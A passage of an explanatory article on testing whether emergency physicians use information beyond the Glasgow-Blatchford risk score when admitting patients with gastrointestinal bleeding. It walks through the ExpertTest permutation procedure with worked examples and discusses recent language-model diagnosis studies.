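# Testing whether human experts add information beyond an algorithm: the case of emergency admissions

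## What is decided in the emergency department, and what would it mean for a physician to add information?

A clinical risk score is a formula that turns a few recorded facts about a patient into a number, which physicians use to help decide whom to admit. If a score predicts well, a hospital may consider admitting patients by the score alone. Whether the hospital would lose information by doing so depends on whether physicians use facts about their patients that the score's inputs do not contain. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) proposed a statistical test for this, called ExpertTest. They tried it on emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding and found strong evidence that physicians use such facts.

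### The admission decision

Acute gastrointestinal bleeding is sudden bleeding in the digestive tract. Patients arrive vomiting blood, or passing red blood or black, tarry stools (melena). Causes include ulcers and varices, which are swollen veins in the esophagus or stomach that usually come with liver disease. *Acute upper gastrointestinal bleeding in the UK* (Nigam, Oakland and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of 5,141 cases of bleeding from the upper part of the tract. Ulcers accounted for 32% of cases and varices for 10%, and no abnormality was found in 33%.

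An emergency physician often cannot tell which of these they are dealing with. The reliable way to find the source is to look with an endoscope from above or a colonoscope from below, but Alur and colleagues note that both procedures are invasive and costly, particularly at short notice. The physician therefore has to decide before either procedure whether to admit the patient or send them home with an appointment for later tests. They base that decision on an examination, some blood results, and what the patient or a relative tells them.

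A patient who is sent home and then bleeds again can die. About 2% of US patients with upper gastrointestinal bleeding die, according to the American College of Gastroenterology's *ACG Clinical Guideline* (Laine, Barkun and colleagues, 2021). In the UK audit, 8.8% died in hospital, though a fifth of the cases were people already in hospital for something else, who tended to be older and sicker.

Admitting a patient who didn't need it is a smaller error, but a common one. US emergency departments admit nearly 80% of patients with upper gastrointestinal bleeding, while Alur and colleagues cite an estimate that 45% need urgent medical intervention. Each unnecessary admission takes up a bed, and the median stay in the UK audit was five days. *Evaluating The Glasgow Blatchford Score for Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding Risk Stratification* gives a 2009 estimate that the condition costs the US $7.6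 billion a year, and suggests that a quarter of patients could safely go home. Laine and colleagues say the main benefit of discharging low-risk patients is economic.

### The Glasgow-Blatchford score

British researchers built the Glasgow-Blatchford score in 2000 from the records of 1,748 patients, as *Risk stratification and scoring systems in upper and lower gastrointestinal bleeding* describes. It estimates the risk that a patient with upper gastrointestinal bleeding will need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or will die within 30 days. It remains the most widely used score for finding low-risk patients, according to *Comparative performance of pre- and post-endoscopic risk scores for outcome prediction*. Staff still make many decisions without it or any other score, and they had recorded no score in 42% of the UK cases.

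The score has nine inputs, all available before anyone performs an endoscopy. Eight of them add points, and the ninth, the patient's sex, only determines how many points a given hemoglobin level adds. The total runs from 0 to 23, and higher means riskier. The table gives the points as Laine and colleagues list them and adds them up for an invented patient, a 61-year-old woman.

| Input | Points | Invented patient | Her points |
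|---|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | 18.2 to under 22.4: 2; 22.4 to under 28: 3; 28 to under 70: 4; 70 or more: 6 | 20 | 2 |
| Hemoglobin (g/dL), by sex | Women: 10 to under 12: 1; under 10: 6. Men: 12 to under 13: 1; 10 to under 12: 3; under 10: 6 | 11.4 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 100–109: 1; 90–99: 2; under 90: 3 | 118 | 0 |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 100 or more: 1 | 88 | 0 |
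| Melena | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Fainting | 2 | No | 0 |
| Liver disease | 2 | No | 0 |
| Heart failure | 2 | No | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 23 | | 4 |

A man with the same results would score 6, because a hemoglobin of 11.4 earns a man three points.

A hospital needs a cut-off to turn a score into a decision, and two percentages describe how well a cut-off works. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with a bad outcome who would be admitted under the cut-off. *Specificity* is the share of patients without one who would be sent home. Laine and colleagues illustrate both with 250 hypothetical patients and a rule of admitting everyone who scores above 1. Of the 100 patients who will need hospital treatment or die, 99 score above 1, so the sensitivity is 99%. Of the other 150, only 50 score 0 or 1, so the specificity is 33%. This rule would admit 199 people, 100 of them needlessly, and send 51 home, one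 of them in error.

Most of the guidelines in force in 2026 put the cut-off at this point. Laine and colleagues conditionally suggest that patients scoring 0 or 1 go home with outpatient follow-up, but they rate the supporting evidence as very low quality. Many studies show that low scorers do well, but very few show what happens when a hospital sends them home. In the one before-and-after study they found, none of the 84 patients who scored 0 and were not admitted later needed hospital treatment or died. The same was true of 103 discharged patients with scores of 0 or 1 in a separate case series. These results are reassuring, although zero events in 103 patients is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

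The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy uses the same cut-off in *Endoscopic diagnosis and management of nonvariceal upper gastrointestinal hemorrhage (NVUGIH)* (2021) and grades its recommendation as strong. Götz, List and colleagues (2025), in *S2k-Leitlinie Gastrointestinale Blutung der Deutschen Gesellschaft für Gastroenterologie, Verdauungs- und Stoffwechselkrankheiten (DGVS)*, also treat a score of 0 or 1 as low risk, in German guidance valid until the end of 2030. For bleeding from the lower tract, they direct physicians to the Oakland score instead. They expect AI systems to replace both scores eventually. One recent model identified patients who did not need admission somewhat better than either score (0.92 against 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking). They add that scores can make a clinical decision easier but cannot replace it.

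England is the exception, because NICE, which issues guidance for the health service there, tells hospitals to consider early discharge only at a score of 0. NICE last reviewed that guideline in November 2018 and found no new evidence affecting it. But Salisbury NHS's *Modified Acute Upper GI Bleeding bundle* has staff consider discharge at 0 or 1. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, also prefers a cutoff of 1 because it identifies significantly more of the low-risk patients.

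### Blood thinners, and four quantities to keep track of

Suppose two women come in with melena and otherwise normal values. Each scores 1, so under the American or European advice both could go home. But one tells the physician that she takes an anticoagulant, a "blood thinner", which makes severe bleeding more likely and is not among the score's nine inputs. The emergency department at Uniklinikum Jena, a German university hospital, allows outpatient care at a score of 0 or 1 but reminds its staff that the score does not account for such drugs.

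In the UK audit, 31% of patients were on anticoagulants, up from 13% in 2007. Their odds of dying in hospital were 43% higher than those of other patients, after Nigam and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, hemoglobin and signs of shock, which cover much of what the score measures. Anticoagulant use can help predict death even if the drugs do not cause it, and an audit cannot show whether they do.

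Alur and colleagues describe the situation with four quantities. The *features*, X, are the recorded facts available to an algorithm, here the nine inputs. The *outcome*, Y, which the physician tries to anticipate, is 1 if the patient suffers an adverse outcome that would have justified admission and 0 otherwise. The *expert decision*, Ŷ (pronounced "Y-hat"), is 1 if the physician admits the patient and 0 if not. Nobody asked these physicians for a forecast, so Alur and colleagues treat the decision as one. *Private information*, U, is anything the physician can use that is not in the features, such as the anticoagulant.

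Information is "private" here only in the sense that the algorithm does not receive it. If the hospital added a box for anticoagulants to its form and gave the answer to the algorithm, the drug would move from U to X, and a physician who took it into account would no longer add information by doing so. The answer may be hard to obtain, because, as Alur and colleagues point out, a patient who has had little contact with the health system may have no record of the prescription, and the physician then learns of it only by asking. Other things a physician learns by examining or talking to a patient are even harder to record on a form.

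X stands for the nine facts themselves, not their total score. One patient can score 4 for fainting and liver disease, while the invented woman scores 4 for melena and two blood results. A more elaborate algorithm could treat those two patients differently, but no algorithm can separate two patients who match on all nine facts if those facts are its only input. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) build on this point in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. A physician who can tell high-risk from low-risk patients within such a matching group must be using something outside the record.

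### When a decision carries information

For a physician to add information, U has to bear on the outcome and it also has to affect the decision. If the patient never mentions her anticoagulant and the physician never asks, the drug may matter a great deal to what happens next, but it cannot shape the choice to admit. A physician might equally act on a hunch that has no connection with bleeding. In both cases the decision and the outcome are *conditionally independent*: once the features are known, the expert decision says nothing more about the outcome. In symbols,

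Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". For an outcome and a decision that are each either 0 or 1, this amounts to saying that among patients with the same features, those whom physicians admit and those whom they send home have the same risk:

P(Y = 1 | X, Ŷ = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X, Ŷ = 0)

Suppose physicians see 100 patients who match on all nine inputs. They admit 60 and discharge 40, and ten of the 100 later suffer an adverse outcome. If six of the ten were admitted and four were discharged, the risk is 10% in both groups, and the decision does not help predict who will have an adverse outcome. If instead nine were admitted and one was discharged, the risks are 15% and 2.5%. In that case, the physicians seem to have sorted the patients by risk using something other than the nine inputs, since those are identical for all 100.

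With only ten adverse outcomes, though, a split of nine to one could be luck. The *p-value* is the probability of a split at least this favorable to the physicians if their decisions carried no information. If the ten adverse outcomes fell on the 100 patients at random, nine or more would land among the 60 admitted about four times in 100. The p-value is therefore 0.04, which does not mean there is a 4% probability that the physicians know nothing extra.

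If physicians have information the algorithm lacks, a hospital can hope for *complementarity*, meaning that human and algorithm together do better than either alone. For example, an algorithm might misjudge 20 patients in 100 and physicians 25, while a procedure that uses both misjudges 15. Alur and colleagues regard added information as necessary for this. It is not sufficient, because somebody still has to find a way to combine the physicians' judgment with the algorithm's that works on the ward.

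A hospital considering automating its admissions can therefore ask whether its physicians are more accurate than the score, and whether they know something about their patients that the features do not contain. Comparing accuracy requires choosing a cut-off and counting the errors on each side, so a different cut-off or a better algorithm may change the answer. Physicians add information if Y ⊥ Ŷ | X fails. Testing this requires no cut-off or rival algorithm, and the result applies to any algorithm built from the same nine features.

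## Why can comparing accuracy give the wrong answer?

Psychologists have compared the accuracy of experts and formulas for more than seventy years. Paul Meehl compared clinical and statistical prediction in a 1954 book, and again with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Science* in 1989. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. In all three works, simple formulas usually predicted at least as well as experts. Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson titled a 1991 chapter on this puzzle "How can experts know so much and predict so badly?"

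Studies in this tradition take cases whose outcomes researchers can check, get predictions for each case from an expert and a formula, and measure how often, or how closely, each matches what happened. This is the right comparison if a hospital must use one and discard the other. But it gives only two overall scores, which don't show whether the expert and the formula are wrong about the same patients. Suppose a formula is right about 70 patients in 100 and an expert about 65. The expert's 65 may all be among the formula's 70, or they may include all 30 patients the formula got wrong.

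Alur and colleagues accept the old finding and expect experts to outperform a good algorithm only rarely. But they argue that an expert who is less accurate than the algorithm may still know something that no algorithm could work out from the features. They give a small mathematical example that readers can check by hand.

### A poor forecaster with something to add

Let the outcome Y be a number this time, such as how severely a patient will bleed compared with the average, so that it can be negative. It has three parts:

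Y = X + U + ε₁

X is the part that the record reveals, U is the part that only the expert can observe, and ε₁ is noise that nobody can predict. The expert sees both X and U but uses them crudely, registering only whether each is above or below average:

Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

Here sign(X) is +1 if X is positive and −1 if it is negative. The last term, ε₂, stands for whatever makes the expert inconsistent. For example, Alur and colleagues mention a study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

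In Alur and colleagues' numerical example, X is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2, and U anywhere between −1 and 1. Both noise terms are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and all four quantities are independent. They measure accuracy by the *mean squared error*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a lower value is better.

The algorithm uses only X, and its best forecast is X itself. Its error is therefore U + ε₁. The average of U² is 1/3 and the average of ε₁² is 1, so the mean squared error is 4/3, or about 1.33.

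The expert's error has four independent parts. Replacing X by its sign adds 1/3 on average, as does replacing U by its sign. The two noise terms add 1 each. The total is 8/3, or about 2.67, which is twice the algorithm's error.

This comparison may be unfair to the expert, whose forecasts could rise and fall with the outcome but be on the wrong scale. Alur and colleagues allow for that by multiplying the forecasts by one constant and adding another, both chosen in hindsight to minimize the expert's error. The best multiplier is one half, which reduces the error to 8/3 − 3/4, or about 1.92, but the expert is still clearly less accurate than the algorithm.

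Now give the expert's report to the algorithm. Since the algorithm knows X, it can subtract sign(X) from the report, which leaves sign(U) + ε₂. That remainder is a noisy hint about U, the very thing the algorithm is missing. The best linear use of it is to add a quarter of the hint to the original forecast:

X + ¼ (Ŷ − sign(X))

The hint has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1/2 with the algorithm's error, so using it lowers the mean squared error by (1/2)² / 2 = 1/8, from 1.33 to about 1.21. Knowing U perfectly would lower it only to 1, because ε₁ would remain. The inaccurate expert therefore provides three-eighths of the possible improvement.

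The accuracy of a combined forecast depends heavily on how the two forecasts are combined. A hospital that simply averaged them would get an error of 1.42, which is worse than using the algorithm alone. If it tried only that, it might decide that the expert was useless.

Compare a second expert, who never looks at U and reports

Ŷ = sign(X) + ε₂

This expert's mean squared error is also 2.67. Ignoring U adds 1/3 to the error, the same amount that the first expert added by reducing U to its sign. After the algorithm subtracts sign(X) from this report, only ε₂ is left, which is pure noise, so its best weight is zero.

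| Forecaster | Error alone | Error after best rescaling | Algorithm's error with the report added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm (sees X) | 1.33 | 1.33 | |
| First expert (uses X and U) | 2.67 | 1.92 | 1.21 |
| Second expert (uses only X) | 2.67 | 2.17 | 1.33 |

A comparison of accuracy would rank these two experts equal, with both far behind the algorithm. But if a hospital dismissed the first expert, it would lose information that no model could recover from the record. It could dismiss the second without losing anything.

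### One hundred patients who look the same

The same thing can happen with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 100 patients have identical features and 40 of them later have an adverse outcome. A physician admits 38 of those 40 and 45 of the other 60.

| | Adverse outcome | No adverse outcome | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 38 | 45 | 83 | 46% |
| Discharged | 2 | 15 | 17 | 12% |
| All patients | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |

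The physician is right about 38 patients who needed admission and 15 who could safely go home, so the physician's accuracy is 53%. An algorithm that has only the features must treat all 100 patients alike. If it discharges everyone, its accuracy is 60%, seven points higher than the physician's, even though it sends home 40 people who then have an adverse outcome.

Yet the risk is almost four times as high among the patients the physician admitted as among those sent home. If the physician had randomly picked 17 people to send home, about seven of them would have had an adverse outcome. A random choice would include two or fewer such patients only about seven times in 1,000. The physician very probably noticed something the features don't include.

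Accuracy doesn't capture this, partly because it gives a needless admission the same weight as a missed bleed, which few hospitals would do. It also doesn't reflect differences in risk that stay on one side of 50%. Patients with a 46% risk and patients with a 12% risk are both more likely than not to be fine, so the most accurate prediction is the same for both groups. Even the best possible use of the physician's decisions could not raise accuracy above 60%.

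### An expert who wins without adding anything

Comparing accuracy can also favor a physician who uses no information beyond what the algorithm receives. In another group of 100 patients, 50 have a fast pulse and 50 a normal one. An adverse outcome occurs in 40 of the patients with a fast pulse and five of the others. The hospital's algorithm receives the pulse along with everything else on the form, but gives it so little weight that it sends all 100 patients home, which is the right decision for 55 of them. A physician who admits only the patients with a fast pulse makes the right decision for 85.

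The physician leads by 30 percentage points, but treats all the patients with a fast pulse alike, and all those with a normal pulse alike. Once the pulse is known, the physician's decision does not help to predict the outcome, so the lead is not evidence of clinical intuition. The hospital could rewrite its algorithm to admit patients with a fast pulse, and the algorithm would then be right about the same 85 patients.

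An expert may beat an algorithm because the expert adds information, or only because the algorithm is weak. The size of the lead doesn't show which explanation is right, because almost anyone can beat a bad enough algorithm.

Alur and colleagues point out that X can also stand for the output of one particular algorithm, instead of the features that go into it. We can then ask the narrower question of whether the expert improves on that algorithm. This physician does, because the algorithm gives all 100 patients the same recommendation and the physician separates them well. The narrower question may be more practical for a hospital that has bought a score and cannot change it. A hospital that can change its score should do that first, and then test whether its physicians still add anything.

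### Where each side draws the line

In all these yes-or-no examples, accuracy depends on both what the physician knows and how much risk the physician tolerates. Suppose the physician privately sorts the earlier 100 patients with identical features into three groups.

| Physician's private view | Patients | Adverse outcomes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 17 | 2 | 12% |
| Middling | 53 | 15 | 28% |
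| High risk | 30 | 23 | 77% |

The physician in the earlier example admits the middling and high-risk groups and is right 53% of the time. If the same physician admitted only the high-risk group, accuracy would rise to 76%, above the 60% for discharging everyone. The physician would know nothing new about any patient, but would send home 17 of the 40 patients with an adverse outcome instead of two. So if two physicians have the same knowledge, the cautious one can be less accurate than the algorithm and the bold one more accurate.

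The algorithm's accuracy changes in the same way. In the bleeding study, the Glasgow-Blatchford score classified 53% of patients correctly at the most cautious cut-off that Alur and colleagues tried and 79% at the least cautious. The physicians classified 55% correctly, so the choice of cut-off largely determines whether the physicians or the algorithm appear more accurate.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) give a more extreme case in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms that advise judges. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate. They regard the choice of threshold as a value judgment, because it sets how many errors of one kind people will accept to avoid errors of the other kind, and data alone cannot determine that.

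A common remedy is to use a measure that does not depend on a threshold. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who does not. It works well for comparing two scores. It is harder to apply to a physician who only admits or discharges, because those decisions reveal a single cut-off and don't show how the physician would rank the patients on either side of it. Even if physicians ranked every patient, comparing AUCs would only show who ranks patients better overall, not whether the physician adds information. In the example with X and U, the expert would rank patients worse than the algorithm and still have information to add.

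### What the contests of 2025 and 2026 measured

Many of these comparisons now test language models instead of simple formulas, and the gaps in accuracy have grown. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, in which a language model simulates a panel of physicians who ask questions, order tests and agree on a diagnosis. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 records of emergency admissions, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

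These results are not an artifact of a threshold, because each side had to name a disease. The system named the correct one far more often. What the results imply about private information depends on what each side could see.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft built an earlier version of the test, using only the journal cases. Each case begins with a summary of two or three sentences. The physician or the AI system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the complete case file, including the final diagnosis, and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. A third model compares the answer with the published diagnosis.

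Microsoft's design is a considerable advance on earlier evaluations. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) notes that most of these set static tasks, such as reading a written summary and producing one diagnosis. In Microsoft's design, a physician or system that does not ask about something never finds it out, as in a real consultation.

In the 2025 version, 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience worked through a text chat with the same gatekeeper, spending about 12 minutes on each case. Nori and colleagues did not let them look anything up, because the answers were online, and they got 20% right. On the hard cases in the 2026 study, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with them, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports. Access to books and websites therefore accounts for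 a modest part of the gap between the physicians and Microsoft's system. Specialists might have closed more of it, but Microsoft compared its system only with individual generalists.

The physicians and the AI system could draw only on the same case file, which matters for the question of private information. This restriction makes the comparison fair, but it also removes U. A physician at the bedside may notice that a patient is gray and sweating, or that his wife shakes her head when he says he hardly drinks. In the simulation, the physician can learn such a detail only if somebody wrote it into the file and the physician thinks to ask for it, in which case the AI system can ask for it too.

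The gatekeeper also has to answer questions that the file does not cover. At first it replied that the information was unavailable, but Nori and colleagues found that people could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic finding that fits the rest of the case, without revealing that it was invented. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers flagged only eight as potentially problematic, and after discussion judged that none had given away the diagnosis.

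That is a sensible solution for testing diagnostic reasoning, but it cannot show what physicians learn from patients. Suppose the gatekeeper had the file of a woman with melena who takes an anticoagulant that nobody recorded. A physician would be right to ask about her medicines, but would learn nothing true about her from the answer. It would be a plausible list written by a language model that has no way of knowing about the drug.

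Simulated cases can still show how much of U a machine could obtain by asking questions. One of Microsoft's cases concerned a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. An ordinary language model treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO raised the possibility early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, and asked about hand sanitizer. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and the system reached the right diagnosis for $795.

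A system that interviews patients could ask every one of them about blood thinners, which is not possible with the nine-item risk score in the bleeding study. Evidence that physicians have private information relative to that score therefore does not necessarily apply to a system like MAI-DxO. However, better performance by MAI-DxO in a simulation would not show that its questions bring out everything a physician notices in the room, because a real patient may be confused, ashamed or too ill to type.

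Using real records instead of simulated conversations solves part of this problem. In 2026 *Science* also published *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, which included experiments on real emergency cases. According to OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*, the model received only the information available at each stage, and the researchers did not clean up the data first. The model matched or exceeded attending physicians in diagnostic accuracy even at the earliest stages, when the record contained the least information.

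That is strong evidence about how well a model can use an emergency record, but the record is partly the work of the staff who examined the patient. If a nurse types that a man looks unwell, or a physician notes that his abdomen is rigid, the model can use those observations as features. A hospital that removed people from the process because of this result might also lose the source of some of the model's best inputs. The result does not show how well the model would do if nobody had examined the patient before the record was written.

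Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the same trade-off in research on judges. Experiments can give people and algorithms the same prediction task, but they leave out much of what a judge would see in court, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. In studies of real decisions, judges have those cues, but it is difficult to establish what would have happened if they had decided otherwise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also warn that an algorithm can outperform judges in a contest and still fail to improve their decisions when it advises them.

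Microsoft's percentages don't even show whether the physicians and the system made the same mistakes. If both had answered the same 100 hard cases at those rates, the system would have missed 17, and the physicians' 36 correct answers could have included all 17 of those cases or none of them.

According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will evaluate them independently. The physicians will have access to information that the system lacks. If the researchers report only which side was right more often, they will have repeated the older contests in a more realistic setting. To find out whether the physicians know something extra, the researchers would have to record the information the system collected on each patient, the physician's judgment, and the eventual outcome. They could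 then check whether physicians correctly told apart patients who looked the same based on the system's information.

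## How does the test for added information work?

Alur and colleagues designed ExpertTest to work from a hospital's records of past patients, without first running a head-to-head comparison between physicians and an algorithm. The records must contain each patient's features, the physician's decision and the outcome.

### The hypothesis that physicians add nothing

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the analyst accepts provisionally and then tries to refute with data. In ExpertTest, the claim is that physicians add no information to the features:

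Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

This can be true of a physician who beats the algorithm, like the one who relied on the pulse. It is also true of a physician who relies on the features and tosses a coin in doubtful cases.

Rejecting the hypothesis points to a limit on every algorithm that uses only X, since any such algorithm must give patients with matching features the same risk. In the earlier example of 100 matching patients, the risk was 15% among the 60 whom physicians admitted and 2.5% among the 40 whom they sent home. The best an algorithm can do is give all 100 a risk of 10%, which has a mean squared error of 0.09. A forecast that also uses the physicians' decisions has an error of about 0.086. The improvement is small, but an algorithm could not achieve it from the nine inputs even with more training data or computing power.

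The result would not apply to a language model that reads the nurse's notes, because adding the notes changes X, the set of features. The hospital would have to run the test again with the notes included.

### Swapping two decisions

Suppose two women, Anna and Beth, match on all nine inputs. The physician admits Anna and sends Beth home. Anna then has an adverse outcome and Beth does not, so the physician was right about both. If an analyst swaps the two decisions in the records, the number of errors rises from zero to two.

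The test exchanges the decisions only in the data and leaves the outcomes unchanged. Alur and colleagues set aside the possibility that the decision affected the outcome, for example because hospital treatment prevented a bleed.

One such pair proves little, because a physician who tossed a coin for a single free bed would give it to Anna half the time. But a short proof shows that if physicians have no private information, the real records and the swapped records are equally likely.

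Let y₁ and ŷ₁ be Anna's outcome and decision, y₂ and ŷ₂ Beth's, and x the features they share. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of an outcome occurring together with a decision is the product of their separate probabilities. If the two cases are also independent of each other, the probability of the real records, given the features, is

P(y₁ | x) · P(ŷ₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x) · P(ŷ₂ | x)

For the swapped records it is

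P(y₁ | x) · P(ŷ₂ | x) · P(y₂ | x) · P(ŷ₁ | x)

These are the same four numbers in a different order, so the two products are equal.

For example, suppose physicians admit 60% of patients like Anna and Beth, and 10% of such patients have an adverse outcome. If the decisions carry no information, the real and swapped records each have a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.0216. Now suppose the risk is 15% among admitted patients and 2.5% among those sent home. Of 100 such patients, nine are admitted and have an adverse outcome, and 39 go home and do not, so the real records have a probability of 0.09 × 0.39, or about 0.035. In the swapped records, the patient sent home has an adverse outcome (one in 100) and the admitted patient does not (51 in 100), so their probability is 0.01 × 0.51, or about 0.005. The real records are therefore about seven times as likely.

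The proof works because Anna and Beth have the same x. If their features differed, the swap would replace P(ŷ₁ | x₁) with P(ŷ₁ | x₂), and the two might not be equal. Alur and colleagues prove a separate bound on the error for pairs that are only nearly identical.

### From one pair to a whole dataset

The analyst can swap the decisions in some pairs and not in others, so ten pairs give 1,024 versions of the records, including the real one. If the two patients in each pair are identical, the null hypothesis makes all the versions equally likely. If the real records contain fewer errors than nearly all the others, then either the physicians were very lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

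ExpertTest turns this into a procedure:

1. Find the two patients whose features are closest and set them aside as a pair. Do the same with the remaining patients until there are L pairs.
2. Toss a fair coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two decisions. On tails, leave them.
3. Compute the *loss* of the resulting dataset, which is a measure of how wrong the decisions are, such as the number of errors.
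4. Return to the real records and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K swapped datasets.
5. Let τ (tau) be the share of the K datasets with a lower loss than the real one. If a dataset ties with the real one, toss a coin to decide whether to count it.

τ serves as the p-value. An analyst who wants a false rejection, meaning a conclusion that physicians add information when they don't, to happen only about 5% of the time rejects the null hypothesis when τ is 0.05 or less. If physicians add nothing, τ is equally likely to fall above or below one half. A value close to 1 would mean that nearly every random reshuffling of the decisions improves them.

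Statisticians have long used shuffling in this way. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes the general method as a local permutation test, in which the analyst shuffles one variable only among cases that have the same features. In *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018), Berrett, Wang and colleagues allow shuffling among all cases but make some shuffles more probable than others. This requires an approximate model of how the shuffled variable depends on the features, which for a hospital would mean modeling how its physicians decide. ExpertTest does not require such a model, but it needs enough patients who closely resemble each other.

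### What the analyst has to choose

The number of pairs, L, determines how much evidence the test uses. Step 1 is *greedy*, meaning it always takes the closest available pair, regardless of which pairs this leaves for later, so the identical pairs come first. Once they run out, a larger L adds pairs that match less and less well, which gives the analyst more evidence but makes the argument about swapping less reliable.

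K affects only the precision of τ. If the true share of better datasets is 6%, an estimate from 1,000 swapped datasets will typically be off by a little under one percentage point, and an estimate from 100 by more than two. Raising K further requires only more computing time, but it cannot make up for a shortage of patients.

The distance defines which patients count as close. For identical patients, the choice of distance doesn't matter, since any sensible distance between them is zero. For the rest, the analyst must decide, for example, whether a pulse ten beats faster is a bigger difference than a hemoglobin level half a gram lower. Ideally, two patients count as close if physicians would be about equally likely to admit them based on the record.

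The analyst must form the pairs without looking at the decisions or outcomes. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) makes this a condition for the whole family of tests. Five patients with identical features can be split into two pairs, with one patient left over, in 15 ways. An analyst who knew the outcomes could choose the pairs that make the physicians look better, and the swapped datasets would no longer be a fair comparison.

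The loss determines which kinds of information the test can detect. The argument about identical pairs holds for any loss, because it shows that whole datasets are equally likely, whatever the analyst computes from them. But with a poorly chosen loss, the test may not detect what the expert knows. The usual losses also make the test one-sided. If physicians admitted the safer patient in each pair, their decisions would carry a lot of information about the outcome, but swaps would reduce the errors and ExpertTest would not reject. This is deliberate, as Alur and colleagues say in their plain-language summary that the test is meant to find out whether human predictions are informative in a way that improves accuracy.

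### Which swaps change the loss

If the loss is the squared error, a little algebra gives the effect of a single swap. It changes the pair's total squared error by

2 (y₁ − y₂)(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)

The change is positive, meaning that the swap makes the forecasts less accurate, if the expert gave the higher forecast to the patient with the higher outcome. Adding a constant to all the expert's forecasts makes no difference, since it cancels in ŷ₁ − ŷ₂. Doubling the forecasts doubles every change, which leaves the ranking of the datasets the same. Forecasts on the wrong scale therefore get the same τ as they would on the right one.

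The formula also distinguishes between the two forecasters who both had a mean squared error of 2.67, only one of whom used the private information U. When two patients have the same X, the part of each forecast that depends on X cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other. For the forecaster who uses U, the remaining difference tends to have the same sign as the difference in outcomes, so most swaps increase the loss. For the other forecaster, the remaining difference is only noise, so swaps are as likely to reduce the loss as to increase it.

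With yes-or-no data, most swaps do not change the loss. If the physician admitted both patients or neither, swapping their decisions changes nothing. If the decisions differ but the outcomes are the same, the swap moves an error from one patient to the other, and the total stays the same. The loss changes only if the two patients differ in both outcome and decision, which happens in four of the 16 possible combinations.

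| Anna | Beth | Errors before the swap | Errors after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcome, admitted | No adverse outcome, discharged | 0 | 2 |
| No adverse outcome, discharged | Adverse outcome, admitted | 0 | 2 |
| Adverse outcome, discharged | No adverse outcome, admitted | 2 | 0 |
| No adverse outcome, admitted | Adverse outcome, discharged | 2 | 0 |

In each *loss-changing pair*, the physician admitted one patient and discharged the other, and exactly one of the two had an adverse outcome. The physician therefore admitted either the patient who needed the bed or the one who did not.

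Alur and colleagues get the same τ whatever weights they give a missed bleed and a needless admission, provided neither weight is negative and at least one is positive. This is because every swap that changes the loss either adds or removes one error of each kind. If both errors have a weight of 1, each of these swaps changes the total loss by 2. If a missed bleed has a weight of 20 and a needless admission a weight of 1, each changes it by 21. In both cases, a swapped dataset has a lower loss than the real one only if more swaps reduced the loss than increased it.

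The physician's general level of caution does not directly affect τ, because swapping never changes the number of admissions, but it does affect the amount of evidence. If a physician admits everyone, no swap changes the loss, so every swapped dataset ties with the real one and τ comes out at about one half. This would mean only that the decisions had not revealed any differences between matching patients, not that the physician knows nothing.

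### Calculating a p-value by hand

In one of Alur and colleagues' runs on the bleeding data, swapping would have changed the loss in only six pairs, increasing it in five and reducing it in one. With 1,000 swapped datasets, τ was 0.061. With so few pairs, this result can be checked by hand.

The coin tosses matter only for the six pairs whose swaps change the loss, and those six tosses can fall in 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways. The swapped dataset has a lower loss than the real one in only one of the 64, where the analyst swaps the one pair that reduces the loss and none of the five that increase it.

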